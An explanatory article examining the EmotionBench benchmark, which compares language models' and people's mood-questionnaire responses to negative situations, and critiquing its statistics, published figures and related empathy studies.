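# Empathy gaps in large language models: how their emotional responses differ from people's and how empathy is tested

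## How does EmotionBench compare models with people?

EmotionBench is a test of how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, respond to emotional situations. It measures how much each of a set of short written situations changes a person's or a model's answers on a mood questionnaire. Huang, Lam and colleagues (2023) introduced the benchmark in *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* with results for five models, and extended it to seven in *Apathetic or Empathetic?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.

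Huang and colleagues wanted models to respond fittingly to events but stay calm when the events were bad, because people find it hard to talk to someone who shows no feeling and dislike someone who loses patience or spreads anxiety. In the slides for their conference talk, they concede that these goals conflict, since responding fittingly requires some emotional expression, which staying calm does not. They resolved this by using people's responses as the target, so any peculiarity of the human sample becomes part of the standard.

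### Where the situations came from

EmotionBench takes its situations from research on appraisal theory, which holds that a person's evaluation of an event shapes the emotion that follows. Someone about to give a speech, for example, may feel anxious if they see it as a threat, or eager if they see it as an opportunity. Psychologists have published many lists of situations that tend to arouse a given emotion. To find them, Huang and colleagues searched Google Scholar, ScienceDirect and Web of Science for the name of each emotion alongside words such as "situations" or "scenarios", which turned up more than 100 papers. They excluded papers that explained an emotion without supplying situations, papers whose descriptions were too vague ("loss of opportunities"), and papers about one group of people, such as anxious doctors and nurses. They extracted 428 situations from the remaining 18 papers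 and sorted them into 36 "factors", or types of cause, such as bullying and bad driving for anger.

All eight emotions are negative, because the researchers worried most about chatbots that express negative feelings towards their users. The table shows how the collection is spread across these emotions. Its counts of tested situations follow from the researchers' rule for the human study, which was to use five situations per factor, except for two jealousy factors that had only two and three.

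| Emotion | Factors | Situations collected | Situations tested | An example from the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 5 | 88 | 25 | Shop clerks chat with each other and ignore you |
| Anxiety | 4 | 45 | 20 | You have to finish a project on time |
| Depression | 6 | 30 | 30 | A photograph reminds you of your late grandmother |
| Frustration | 4 | 25 | 20 | You fall asleep at home and miss a party |
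| Jealousy | 4 | 27 | 15 | An acquaintance paid far less for the same laptop |
| Guilt | 4 | 102 | 20 | You crossed the road on a red light |
| Fear | 5 | 59 | 25 | A stranger leaps from the bushes to attack you |
| Embarrassment | 4 | 52 | 20 | The shop alarm goes off as you walk out |
| Total | 36 | 428 | 175 | |

The published comparison uses the 175 situations that both the models and the people received. The better-known figure of 428 is the number of situations in the full dataset.

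Before using the situations, the researchers rewrote them in the second person, replaced "somebody" with a specific character such as a classmate, and turned abstractions into concrete events. For example, an outcome you cannot control became the result of an interview. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the specific details (the 2023 version of the paper credits ChatGPT). GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, so it rated situations it had partly written, although the human participants read the same text.

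The rewriting affects how hard the test is. Some of the rewritten texts nearly name the feeling. One calls the empty side of a bed a painful reminder of lost love, so a respondent could recognize the sadness from the wording alone. The line about crossing on a red light has no such emotional wording, so a respondent has to infer the guilt from the situation.

### Default, imagination, evoked

The main questionnaire is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), which psychologists have used since 1988. It lists ten positive feeling words, such as excited and inspired, and ten negative ones, such as upset and afraid. The respondent rates each word from 1 to 5. Adding up each set gives a positive score and a negative score, both between 10 and 50.

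Take the situation in which a boy kicks a ball at you on purpose and everybody laughs. The procedure has three steps:

1. The respondent fills in PANAS with no situation in view. The result is the default score.
2. The respondent reads about the boy and the ball, with an instruction to imagine being the protagonist.
3. The respondent fills in PANAS again. The result is the evoked score.

The quantity of interest is the difference, which the researchers calculate separately for the positive and the negative score:

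**change = evoked score − default score**

The situation with the ball belongs to the bullying factor of anger. Across that factor, people's negative scores rose by 7.7 points, from an average default of 13.6 to about 21.3.

A model completes the steps in separate queries. A standing instruction tells it to reply only with numbers from 1 to 5. The message then tells the model to imagine being the protagonist of the situation and to rate each item on the questionnaire, where 1 means "not at all" and 5 means "very much". For the default measure, the researchers left out only the sentence about the situation. Other researchers paraphrase questionnaire items in case the originals were in a model's training data, but Huang and colleagues kept the original wording because they judged that changing it would make the questionnaire invalid. They did change the label for 5, which is "extremely" on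 the original scale.

EmotionBench has a human baseline only for PANAS, which names feelings outright. The researchers also gave GPT-3.5-Turbo eight harder questionnaires, which ask how far the respondent agrees with statements instead of asking directly about emotions, but no people filled these in.

### The people

The human baseline consists of 1,266 responses from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies. Respondents came from various parts of the world, and they had to speak fluent English as a first language and have no ongoing mental illness. Each earned £0.30. The researchers recommended finishing in two and a half minutes because they thought first impressions were more genuine. Two rounds of PANAS require forty ratings, which leaves less than four seconds per rating even if the respondent spends no time imagining the scene.

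The researchers collected at least seven responses for each situation, or 35 for a factor with five situations. They chose the number with a power calculation, which estimates how many respondents a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. The calculation gave 34 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (half a standard deviation) at a significance level of 0.05. However, the published tests use a significance level of 0.01, which would require about fifty. Thirty-five people are enough to detect a large shift but rather few for a small one. Seven are too few to establish how people react to any single situation, so the comparison is only worth making for factors, emotions and the benchmark as a whole.

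The published human figures for the middle level, the average for each emotion, contain an error. In the row for each emotion's average, the table repeats the numbers for that emotion's first factor. For depression, it lists a negative change of 10.1, which is the value for failing at an important goal, but the six depression factors average 11.9. The main results table has the same error. The overall human averages agree with the 36 factor rows, so they are safe to use.

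EmotionBench's single human average is also limited to people whose first language is English, so a model that matched it exactly might still respond unlike people elsewhere. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compares models with people from two cultural groups. In negative situations, particularly social ones, one group tended more than the other towards "disengaging" emotions, such as anger, which set a person apart from others.

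### The models

Three of the seven models came from OpenAI (Text-Davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4), three from Meta (LLaMA-2 in two sizes and LLaMA-3.1-8B) and one from the French company Mistral (Mixtral-8x22B). The GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 versions date from June 2023, and several later generations have since replaced them.

Huang and colleagues set the temperature of every model to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0 it nearly always gives its most likely answer. They ran each situation ten times in separate queries, shuffling the questionnaire items each time because order can affect a model's answers. They also tried three other prompt templates on GPT-3.5-Turbo with the anger situations and found similar averages.

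To decide whether a situation had changed a model's score, the researchers first used an F-test to check whether the default and evoked scores were equally spread out. They then compared the two averages, using Student's t-test if the spreads were equal and Welch's t-test if they weren't. Both t-tests measure the difference between the averages relative to the variation in the scores.

An outside group, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), rebuilt EmotionBench in *Shachi*, a framework for simulations with language-model agents, and ran it on GPT-3.5-Turbo with three question orders. Their scores differed from the original ones by 3.37 on average, compared with 13.82 for random answers, so the results were roughly reproducible. An error of that size is still a problem for this model, because its average change in negative score was within about three points of zero for every emotion.

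### What a gap between model and human scores can mean

In EmotionBench, people and models read the same texts and fill in the same questionnaire, and the default measure separates a respondent's starting mood from their reaction. These strengths make it possible to show whether a written situation reliably changes a model's ratings, in which direction, and whether the average change is larger or smaller than people's.

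The standard deviation of people's scores reflects differences between individuals, such as their mood beforehand, whether they have been bullied and how well they picture the scene, while a model's reflects variation when the same system is asked again with the twenty words shuffled. GPT-4's default negative score was 10 in every run, giving a standard deviation of zero, compared with 5.5 for people. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is steadier than people, because no individual was asked ten times. *Expressing Social Emotions* reports a similar case, in which models playing a member of one cultural group gave identical ratings for positive emotions in negative personal situations across all independent samples.

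The same problem affects the significance tests. When repeated runs hardly vary, even a small shift is statistically significant. A significant result for a model therefore means that the situation reliably changes its output, while for people it means that the population average probably changed. Each test also compares a respondent group only with its own default. The tables include no test of whether a model's change differs from the human change, so readers have to judge that from the size of the numbers.

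The size of those changes depends on the starting score. The average person began with a positive score of 28 and could lose at most 18 points before reaching the floor of the scale, while a model that starts near 50 can lose 40. Two respondents with the same evoked score can therefore show very different changes, so a fair comparison needs the evoked scores as well.

PANAS totals also do not show which emotion a situation aroused. If a model answered the ball-kicking story with guilt and fear where people felt anger, the ten negative ratings could still add up to the human total. One of the frustration situations is a friend in a coma. Most people would presumably feel something other than frustration, but the total cannot show whether they did. The researchers did not ask anyone how they appraised the events, although appraisal is central to the theory that supplied the situations.

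People who read about a menacing stranger are sitting safely at a computer, so their ratings reflect how briefly imagining the situation made them feel, or how they thought it should make them feel. Han (2022), a thesis based on a survey of about 1,000 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic, compared emotions from short stories, videos and real life. In all three, most of the variation in people's ratings came down to how pleasant the emotion was and how aroused the person felt. This is some reason to trust written situations for the broad direction of a response, but it does not establish that an imagined attack raises the score as much as a real one. *AttuneBench* (2026) instead has people fill in PANAS before and after real conversations on randomly assigned topics, so the second questionnaire follows something that happened to them.

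Huang and colleagues describe EmotionBench as a test of empathy, but the respondent always imagines being the protagonist, such as the person a boy kicks a ball at. Empathy in the ordinary sense concerns another person's feelings, and a respondent could do well on this benchmark without considering anyone else's.

### The check with positive situations

Every situation in EmotionBench is negative, so a model could appear to respond as people do by reporting negative emotions regardless of what it read. The researchers tested for this only with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They rewrote one situation from each factor by hand to be positive or at least neutral. For example, a parent who cannot keep promises to the children became one who keeps them all. With ten runs for each, the model's positive score was 14.3 points higher for the rewritten situations than for the originals, and its negative score was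 10.4 points lower.

So GPT-3.5-Turbo did distinguish good news from bad, though not consistently. The rewritten frustration situations did not significantly lower its negative score, and for the uncertainty factor that score rose by 3.6 points. These changes are also measured from the model's scores after the bad situations, not from its default scores. The original situations had lowered its positive score by 15.4 points on average, so a gain of 14.3 returns it roughly to the default. This comparison is approximate because the rewrites cover only 36 situations, but it suggests that good news mostly returned the model's ratings to their usual level rather than raising them above it.

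The researchers did not test the positive versions on people, so it is unknown whether people would respond in the same way. They left a systematic study of positive emotions to future work. *Expressing Social Emotions* includes human ratings for positive situations, but it scores the balance between engaging and disengaging emotions, so its ratings cannot replace the missing human PANAS scores.

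## How far did GPT-4 and other models depart from human reactions?

GPT-4 reacted to bad events in the same direction as people, but far more strongly. Its positive score fell and its negative score rose for all 36 factors. On average, the positive score fell by 27.6 points, compared with 5.1 for people, and the negative score rose by 22.2, compared with 10.4. Huang and colleagues wrote in their conference slides that the models responded accurately, differed in intensity and did not match human norms.

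The table shows averages over all tested situations. In their main tables, Huang and colleagues list only the default scores and the changes from them, and adding the two gives the evoked scores.

| Respondent | Default positive | Default negative | Change in positive | Change in negative | Evoked positive | Evoked negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0 | 13.6 | −5.1 | +10.4 | 22.9 | 24.0 |
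| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 10.0 | −27.6 | +22.2 | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.2 | 26.3 | −15.4 | +0.2 | 23.8 | 26.5 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 47.7 | 25.9 | −21.5 | +11.6 | 26.2 | 37.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 43.0 | 34.2 | −4.1 | +3.3 | 38.9 | 37.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 41.0 | 22.7 | −7.8 | +7.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 48.2 | 33.0 | −24.7 | +3.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 31.9 | 10.0 | −10.8 | +19.3 | 21.1 | 29.3 |

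All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer systems have since replaced them.

### How much of GPT-4's gap comes from its default score

A model's change can differ from people's because the model started somewhere else, because it ended somewhere else, or both. The arithmetic separates the two:

**gap in change = gap in evoked score − gap in default score**

With no situation to respond to, GPT-4 gave nearly every positive word the top rating, so its default positive score was 21.8 points above people's. Once it had a bad situation to respond to, it rated words such as "excited" and "inspired" about as low as people did, and its positive score ended 0.7 points below theirs. GPT-4's score therefore fell 22.5 points more than people's, and its higher default accounts for 97% of that difference.

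For each of the eight emotions, GPT-4's evoked positive score is within about three and a half points of people's, so the overall agreement doesn't come from averaging over very different emotions. Other models show this agreement too. All of the seven models except the two LLaMA-2 models had evoked positive scores between 21.1 and 26.2, although their default scores ranged from 31.9 to 49.8.

The negative score is different. GPT-4's default score was 3.6 points below people's and its evoked score was 8.2 points above theirs, so the gap in change is 11.8 points. About 70% of that gap remains when only the evoked scores are compared. People's evoked ratings averaged 2.4 per negative word, slightly above "a little", while GPT-4's averaged 3.2, slightly above "a fair amount". Part of this difference may arise because a person at a computer reports a passing feeling about an imagined event, whereas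 a model may be rating how the protagonist would feel if the event were real. EmotionBench cannot determine how much this contributes.

EmotionBench's human participants seem to have been in ordinary moods, so their scores probably didn't exaggerate the gap in defaults. They averaged 28.0 on the positive PANAS score and 13.6 on the negative, close to the student norms of about 29.7 and 14.8 in *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*. GPT-4's positive default is about two and a half standard deviations above both groups' averages.

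In the 2023 version of the EmotionBench paper, Huang and colleagues wrote that the models' final positive scores were similar to people's, while their final negative scores were higher, except for GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The 2024 version says more loosely that the intensity of evoked emotions "tends to be similar" in models and people. The earlier description fits the numbers better, because Text-Davinci-003, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B all ended more than 12 points above people on the negative score, a larger gap than GPT-4's.

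### Which situations moved GPT-4 and people most

Both versions of the paper contain the mistake in the human averages for each emotion, so comparing emotions requires corrected figures. For each emotion, the table shows the published human rise in negative score, the corrected rise (the mean across that emotion's factors), and GPT-4's rise, which the mistake does not affect.

| Emotion | People, as published | People, corrected | GPT-4 |
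|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | +13.1 | +13.5 | +27.0 |
| Depression | +10.1 | +11.9 | +23.2 |
| Fear | +12.1 | +11.6 | +24.2 |
| Embarrassment | +11.1 | +11.1 | +23.2 |
| Frustration | +10.9 | +10.2 | +20.3 |
| Anger | +9.9 | +9.0 | +21.2 |
| Anxiety | +8.8 | +8.5 | +20.0 |
| Jealousy | +6.2 | +6.9 | +16.0 |

With the corrections, depression ranks second among people's reactions instead of fifth. The positive scores all change by less than one point. The main finding still holds, since GPT-4's negative score rose 9 to 14 points more than people's for every emotion.

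In the corrected figures, GPT-4's negative score rose roughly twice as much as people's, but the emotions ranked in nearly the same order. Guilt situations raised the score most for both GPT-4 and people, and jealousy situations raised it least.

The agreement is weaker for individual factors. Across all 36, the correlation between GPT-4's rises in negative score and people's is about 0.55. Some of the mismatch is noise, because each human figure rests on only about 35 responses, but some differences are too large to dismiss easily. People's negative score rose by 14.8 after the death of a loved one and by 10.1 after failure at an important goal, while GPT-4's rose by 17.6 and 29.8.

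GPT-4 scored much higher than people on negative emotion in some situations but not in others. For the death of a loved one, its evoked negative score was 27.6, slightly below people's 28.4, and for social isolation both scores were 31.8. For failure, GPT-4 scored 39.8 and people 23.7. The wording of PANAS may contribute to this difference. Its negative list includes "guilty", "ashamed" and "nervous", which suit a failure, but has no word for sadness or loneliness. Huang and colleagues suggest that models did better when a situation was close to a word on the questionnaire, but their main example is depression, which is hard to reconcile with that list.

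Mixtral's published results for guilt also contain a mistake. The table shows its positive score falling by 33.3 points for broken promises, from a default of 31.9, which is impossible on a scale with a minimum of 10. The guilt figures make sense if someone subtracted LLaMA-3.1-8B's default scores instead of Mixtral's. With Mixtral's own defaults, the average change for guilt is −12.6 instead of −28.9 in the positive score and +23.9 instead of +0.9 in the negative score, and these corrected values reproduce the published overall row. Guilt situations therefore probably raised Mixtral's negative score about as much as they raised GPT-4's, although the printed figures show almost no change.

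### Why the LLaMA-2 models look most human

EmotionBench's tables present a model's reaction as a change from its default, so one way to judge emotional alignment, or how closely a model's emotional responses match people's, is to compare these changes with the human ones. By this measure, the two LLaMA-2 models are closest to people and GPT-4 is furthest from them.

The table shows the difference between each model's positive score and people's, plus the same difference for the negative score, ignoring whether the model was too high or too low. A smaller number means a closer match.

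| Model | Distance in change | Distance in default score | Distance in evoked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 6.1 | 22.1 | 16.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 8.1 | 35.6 | 29.5 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 14.6 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 17.6 | 32.0 | 16.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.5 | 23.9 | 3.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 26.5 | 39.6 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4 | 34.3 | 25.4 | 8.9 |

LLaMA-2-7B ranks second on change but last on evoked scores, while GPT-4 ranks last on change and third on evoked scores. This reversal is much larger than a difference of a point or two, which would mean little here.

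LLaMA-2-7B's high ranking is especially doubtful. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the model had trouble understanding and following the PANAS instructions, and they attributed its small changes in score to this. Before any situation was described, its ratings averaged 4.3 for positive words and 3.4 for negative words, which would mean feeling very good and fairly bad at once. After the bad situations, the averages were 3.9 and 3.8. We would expect such scores from a respondent who hardly distinguishes between the words.

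People's scores change only modestly, which gives an unresponsive model an advantage. A program that answered 3 to every question, whatever the situation, would have a change of zero on both scores. Its distance from people would be 5.1 + 10.4 = 15.5, smaller than the distances of four of the seven models: Text-Davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo, LLaMA-3.1-8B and GPT-4. This distance is therefore not enough on its own to measure emotional alignment.

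A model's score can change by about as much as people's and still be far from theirs. Text-Davinci-003's negative score rose by 11.6 points, the closest of any model to the human rise of 10.4, but it started 12.3 points above the human score and ended 13.5 points above it. Huang and colleagues single this model out for low emotional robustness, or steadiness, because its scores fluctuated so much, although GPT-4's scores changed more on both scales.

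Ranking models by evoked scores alone is no better. GPT-3.5-Turbo comes first even though its average negative score barely moved, because its default score was already higher than the score people reached after reading something bad. The average also combines large changes in opposite directions, including a rise of 9.3 points for chronic stress and a fall of 7.0 for disappointments. The 2023 version of the paper reports that the model gave the maximum negative score to one situation, in which older students physically bully a smaller, defenceless classmate. Unusually for EmotionBench, the person suffering in that situation is not the protagonist.

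A fair judgement therefore needs both the default and the evoked score. Mixtral is the only model close to people on both, but its positive default score varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points across repeated runs of the same questionnaire with the words in a different order. On a scale from 10 to 50, a spread that wide suggests that some runs scored very low and others very high. The average of 31.9 is close to a typical person's score, but few of the individual runs may have been.

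### Do models mind when somebody else gets a bargain?

One jealousy factor concerns material possessions. In its example, you pay $1,150 for a laptop and post about it on social media, and an acquaintance then tells you they bought the same one for $650. Huang and colleagues report that all the GPT and LLaMA models responded with less negative emotion, whereas people responded with more. They conclude that language models do not feel envy in such cases but show "a sense of pleasure" at the other person's good fortune.

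The paper's detailed results contradict this claim for GPT-4, whose negative score rose by 8.1 points. The 2023 version contains both the claim and the same figure. The claim does not mention Mixtral, whose negative score rose by 9.0 points.

| Respondent | Default negative | Change in negative | Evoked negative | Evoked positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.6 | +6.9 | 20.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4 | 10.0 | +8.1 | 18.1 | 33.6 |
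| Mixtral-8x22B | 10.0 | +9.0 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 25.9 | −9.7 | 16.2 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 26.3 | −11.6 | 14.7 | 34.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 34.2 | −1.9 (not significant) | 32.3 | 43.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 22.7 | −10.4 | 12.3 | 38.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 33.0 | −22.1 | 10.9 | 47.6 |

The default scores also affect this comparison. GPT-4 and Mixtral started at 10, the lowest possible negative score, so their scores could only stay level or rise. The other five models started between 22.7 and 34.2, so theirs had plenty of room to fall. The contrast is smaller in the evoked scores. Text-Davinci-003 ended only two points below GPT-4, although its score had fallen by 9.7 and GPT-4's had risen by 8.1.

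Still, the starting point does not explain everything. Text-Davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3.1-8B all gave this factor their lowest negative score of the 36 factors. LLaMA-3.1-8B's score fell almost to the bottom of the scale, although it was above 30 after most other bad situations. When the researchers rewrote one of the bargain stories to be positive or neutral, neither of GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores changed significantly, which suggests that the model had not treated the original as very negative. The observation about missing envy is reasonable for these four models.

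The results do not support the claim about pleasure, because no model's positive score rose significantly. Four models' scores fell significantly, LLaMA-2-13B's fell by too little to be significant, and the other two hardly changed.

 Some of these scores did stay very high, such as LLaMA-3.1-8B's 47.6, but they had been just as high with no situation in view.

The evidence about bargains is also limited. This factor has only two situations, each with at least seven human responses, so the human results may rest on as few as 14 responses. The laptop story might arouse regret at having overpaid, or anger at the shop, as easily as envy, and a PANAS total does not distinguish between these emotions. In the related factor about experiences, where an acquaintance describes a cheap holiday in Patagonia, even people's negative score did not rise significantly.

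Three models reacted more negatively than people to a partner's infidelity with someone of the opposite sex, so the results don't show that models lack jealousy in general. In this situation, the negative score rose by 23.3 points for GPT-4, 16.4 for Text-Davinci-003 and 11.2 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 6.2 for people.

### Can training on human answers close the gap?

Huang and colleagues also tested whether their human data could make models respond more like people. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-3.1-8B by continuing the models' training on 866 of the 1,266 human responses, and kept the other 400 for testing. The results cover only the negative score.

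| Respondent | Default negative | Evoked negative | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the test set | 14.2 | 25.9 | +11.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, original | 25.9 | 24.8 | −1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | 10.6 | 25.2 | +14.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, original | 33.0 | 36.5 | +3.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 10.3 | 15.0 | +4.7 |

After the training, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores were close to people's. Nearly all of the improvement was in its default score, since its evoked score had already been within 1.1 points of the human one. Because the default score was now lower, the model's score rose clearly after bad situations, by slightly more than people's did.

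Fine-tuning also brought LLaMA-3.1-8B's default score closer to people's, from 18.8 points too high to 3.9 points too low. Its evoked score went from 10.6 points above people's to 10.9 points below, so it was no closer than before. After a bad situation, the model's score still rose less than half as much as people's did. Huang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models matched people more closely both by default and after a situation, but LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model whose fine-tuned version they released to the public, did so only by default.

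Both fine-tuned models also had default scores close to the minimum of 10, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.1, compared with 6.4 for people. This may be because most people choose 1 for most negative words when nothing bad is in front of them. A model that always gives the most common answer for each word would then score about 10, while the human average is higher because some people are having a bad day.

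The test provides little evidence of how the models would handle situations they had not seen. Huang and colleagues describe dividing the responses, rather than the situations, into training and test sets, and each situation had at least seven responses. A random division would put almost every situation in both sets, so a model could do well by learning the usual answers to those particular stories. The missing positive scores are a larger limitation, because the published results do not show whether fine-tuning lowered the positive defaults of GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-3.1-8B, which were originally 11 and 20 points above people's.

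## Can models connect different situations that arouse the same emotion?

A respondent can do well on PANAS by matching a story to a word such as "upset". Huang and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the emotion from one situation would have to affect a model's answers about quite different situations. They conclude in the abstract of the 2024 paper that language models "cannot establish connections between similar situations". However, they ran this test only on GPT-3.5-Turbo and not on people, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 would fail or that people would succeed.

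### The eight questionnaires

The procedure is the same as for PANAS, but the questionnaire is different. GPT-3.5-Turbo read situations meant to arouse anger, such as one in which you say 40 and your classmates contradict you by saying 70. It then filled in the Aggression Questionnaire, which includes the statement "Once in a while I can't control the urge to strike another person." This statement has nothing to do with numbers or classmates, so if the model agreed with it more after reading about the argument than before, Huang and colleagues would infer that it had linked the two situations through anger.

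They chose one questionnaire for each emotion. The possible scores in the table follow from the number of items and answer options.

| Emotion | Questionnaire | Possible scores | Default score | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Aggression Questionnaire | 29–203 | 128.3 | +1.3 |
| Anxiety | Depression Anxiety Stress Scales (DASS-21) | 0–63 | 32.5 | −2.3 |
| Depression | Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II) | 0–63 | 0.2 | +6.4 (significant) |
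| Frustration | Frustration Discomfort Scale | 28–140 | 91.6 | −7.5 |
| Jealousy | Multidimensional Jealousy Scale | 24–168 | 83.7 | −0.1 |
| Guilt | Guilt and Shame Proneness scale | 16–112 | 81.3 | −2.6 |
| Fear | Fear Survey Schedule | 52–260 | 140.6 | −0.3 |
| Embarrassment | Brief Fear of Negative Evaluation scale | 12–60 | 39.0 | +0.2 |

Only the depression score changed significantly, and the published figure for its average rise is wrong. The six depression factors raised the score by between 2.5 points (winter) and 19.3 points (romantic loss). The six rises average 12.6 points, about twice the published 6.4. All six were significant, so the mistake affects only the size of the effect.

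Two other published averages also don't match their factors. The anxiety factors average +1.0, but the published average is −2.3, which would be correct if one factor's +6.6 should have been −6.6. The jealousy factors average −2.3 when weighted by their number of situations, compared with the published −0.1. Both discrepancies are small compared to the variation in the default scores.

### Why most of the scores may have stayed the same

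The statement about sometimes being unable to help striking someone begins with "once in a while", so it describes a lasting tendency. An argument about 40 and 70 shouldn't create that tendency in a calm person, so a sensible respondent would give the same answer before and after the argument.

Six of the eight questionnaires have this problem because they measure traits, which are lasting dispositions, and not states, which are how someone feels at the moment. For example, the Aggression Questionnaire asks how well each statement describes the respondent, and the guilt questionnaire asks how likely the respondent would be to feel guilty in various hypothetical cases. Imagining one event should barely change the answers, so on this view GPT-3.5-Turbo's steady scores were correct.

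The depression questionnaire covers current symptoms and its scores did change, which fits the objection. But DASS-21 covers the past week and its scores didn't change, so the difference between states and traits can't explain all the results. The model may have taken the DASS-21 questions literally, since imagining something now doesn't alter what happened last week.

The depression stories also overlap with their questionnaire, the BDI-II. The chronic stress example mentions sleepless nights, and the questionnaire has an item about sleep. A model could raise its score by recognizing the same symptom in both texts, without connecting two situations through an emotion.

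A change was also much easier to detect for depression than for some other emotions. The default depression score was almost at the minimum and had a standard deviation of only 0.6, so even a small rise was statistically significant. The default jealousy score had a standard deviation of 20.3. If that score came from ten runs, the minimum that Huang and colleagues report, a change would have had to reach roughly 20 points to be significant. The jealousy score fell by 12.9 points after the stories about someone else's bargain, which was not a significant change.

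GPT-3.5-Turbo was also a poor choice of model for this test. The Aggression Questionnaire score can rise only if the situation arouses anger and that anger then affects the answers about other situations. On PANAS, this model's negative score fell by 2.5 points after the anger situations. Since it didn't report more negative emotion, its unchanged aggression score doesn't show whether anger would have carried over. GPT-4 would have been far more informative to test, because its negative score rose sharply after the same situations.

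Huang and colleagues could reply that trait questionnaires work differently for a model. A person can draw on decades of memories, but a model playing the protagonist knows only what is in the story. It might reasonably infer from a story about a furious argument that the protagonist has a temper. People's moods may also affect their answers about their traits, and the test requires only a detectable rise in scores. This defence is fair, but it depends on people's scores rising too, which the researchers could have checked by giving the Aggression Questionnaire to the people who read the anger situations.

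### Matching personal stories

A more direct test is to present two stories and ask whether they are emotionally similar. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Empathic Similarity in Personal Narratives*, did this with 1,568 stories drawn from social media, an existing collection of diary-like stories, and transcripts of people talking about their lives and careers. They define empathic similarity as how much the narrators of two stories would empathize with each other. In their example, a narrator who is lonely in a small town and one who feels isolated at a new job are likely to empathize with each other, even though a third narrator's story is closer to the small-town story in literal content.

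The definition of empathic similarity uses three features of a story: its main event, the narrator's emotional reaction, and its moral or takeaway. Raters compared 2,000 pairs of stories on each feature and on overall empathic similarity, using a scale from 1 to 4. Because the stories were long, the raters read summaries written by ChatGPT.

Overall ratings of empathic similarity correlated most strongly with similarity in moral (0.76), then event (0.69) and emotion (0.65). Empathic similarity therefore involves more than shared emotion, and a system could predict the ratings fairly well by comparing events.

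The two raters of each pair often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.14 for empathic similarity and 0.23 for similarity of emotion. Shen and colleagues report that 73% of the ratings were within one point of each other, but that isn't a very demanding standard on a four-point scale.

They then compared the raters with several systems, including SBERT, a small model that compares the meanings of texts, and BART, a small language model.

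| System | Rank correlation with raters | Pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.30 | 63% |
| SBERT, fine-tuned on the ratings | 0.35 | 65% |
| BART | 0.12 | 57% |
| BART, fine-tuned on the ratings | 0.34 | 65% |
| GPT-3 | 0.03 | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 0.20 | 56% |
| ChatGPT with five examples | 0.28 | 63% |

GPT-3 labeled every pair similar, so its 51% is the score a system gets without distinguishing between pairs. The best systems did only moderately better, but disagreement between raters limits how well any system could do. Alpha was 0.17 for the test pairs. If we treat it as an estimate of reliability, even a perfect predictor of average opinion would reach a correlation of only about 0.54 with the average of two raters' scores.

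The ChatGPT in this table is GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that Huang and colleagues said could not link situations. When asked directly, it could match stories somewhat as people do, although similar events in the stories may account for part of its success. All of these systems are now outdated, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Shen and colleagues also asked 150 people to write a personal story and then read two others, one chosen by the fine-tuned BART model and one by the original SBERT. People empathized more with the stories BART chose, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small difference. When they didn't empathize with a story, it was usually because its events were too different from their own. People, too, sometimes fail to connect different situations, so a test shouldn't assume that people always succeed.

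Researchers still use this work. *Social Robots as Social Proxies for Fostering Connection and Empathy Towards Humanity* (2025) describes a robot that uses the fine-tuned BART model to find stories its users can relate to. *Social Story Frames* (2025) criticizes the measure as narrow because it overlaps with only two of the ten aspects of readers' responses in the paper's own scheme.

### Picking the odd one out

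Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, asked two models to directly compare the emotions evoked by 2,180 short videos, most of them a few seconds long. In each trial, a model had to choose which of three videos evoked a noticeably different emotional response from the other two. Qwen2-VL received the videos themselves, while Llama-3.1 received written descriptions of them. Together, the models made more than 12 million choices.

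Du and colleagues used these choices to make a map for each model, placing videos close together if the model tended to pair them. They then tried to identify which of 27 emotions was the main one in each video from its position. The correct emotion was among the three nearest for 72% of videos on Llama's map and 70% on Qwen's, compared with about 11% for three random guesses. The models therefore grouped many of the videos by emotion, although nobody had given them a list of emotions.

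There are two problems with using these results to judge whether models connect *different* situations. First, videos that arouse the same emotion often have similar content. Both models grouped videos associated with adoration, for example, but many of these showed cute animals, and a model could group them by noticing the animals. Second, the researchers simulated the human choices instead of asking people to make them. They used earlier ratings of each video and treated the two videos with the most similar ratings as the pair. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest collecting real human choices.

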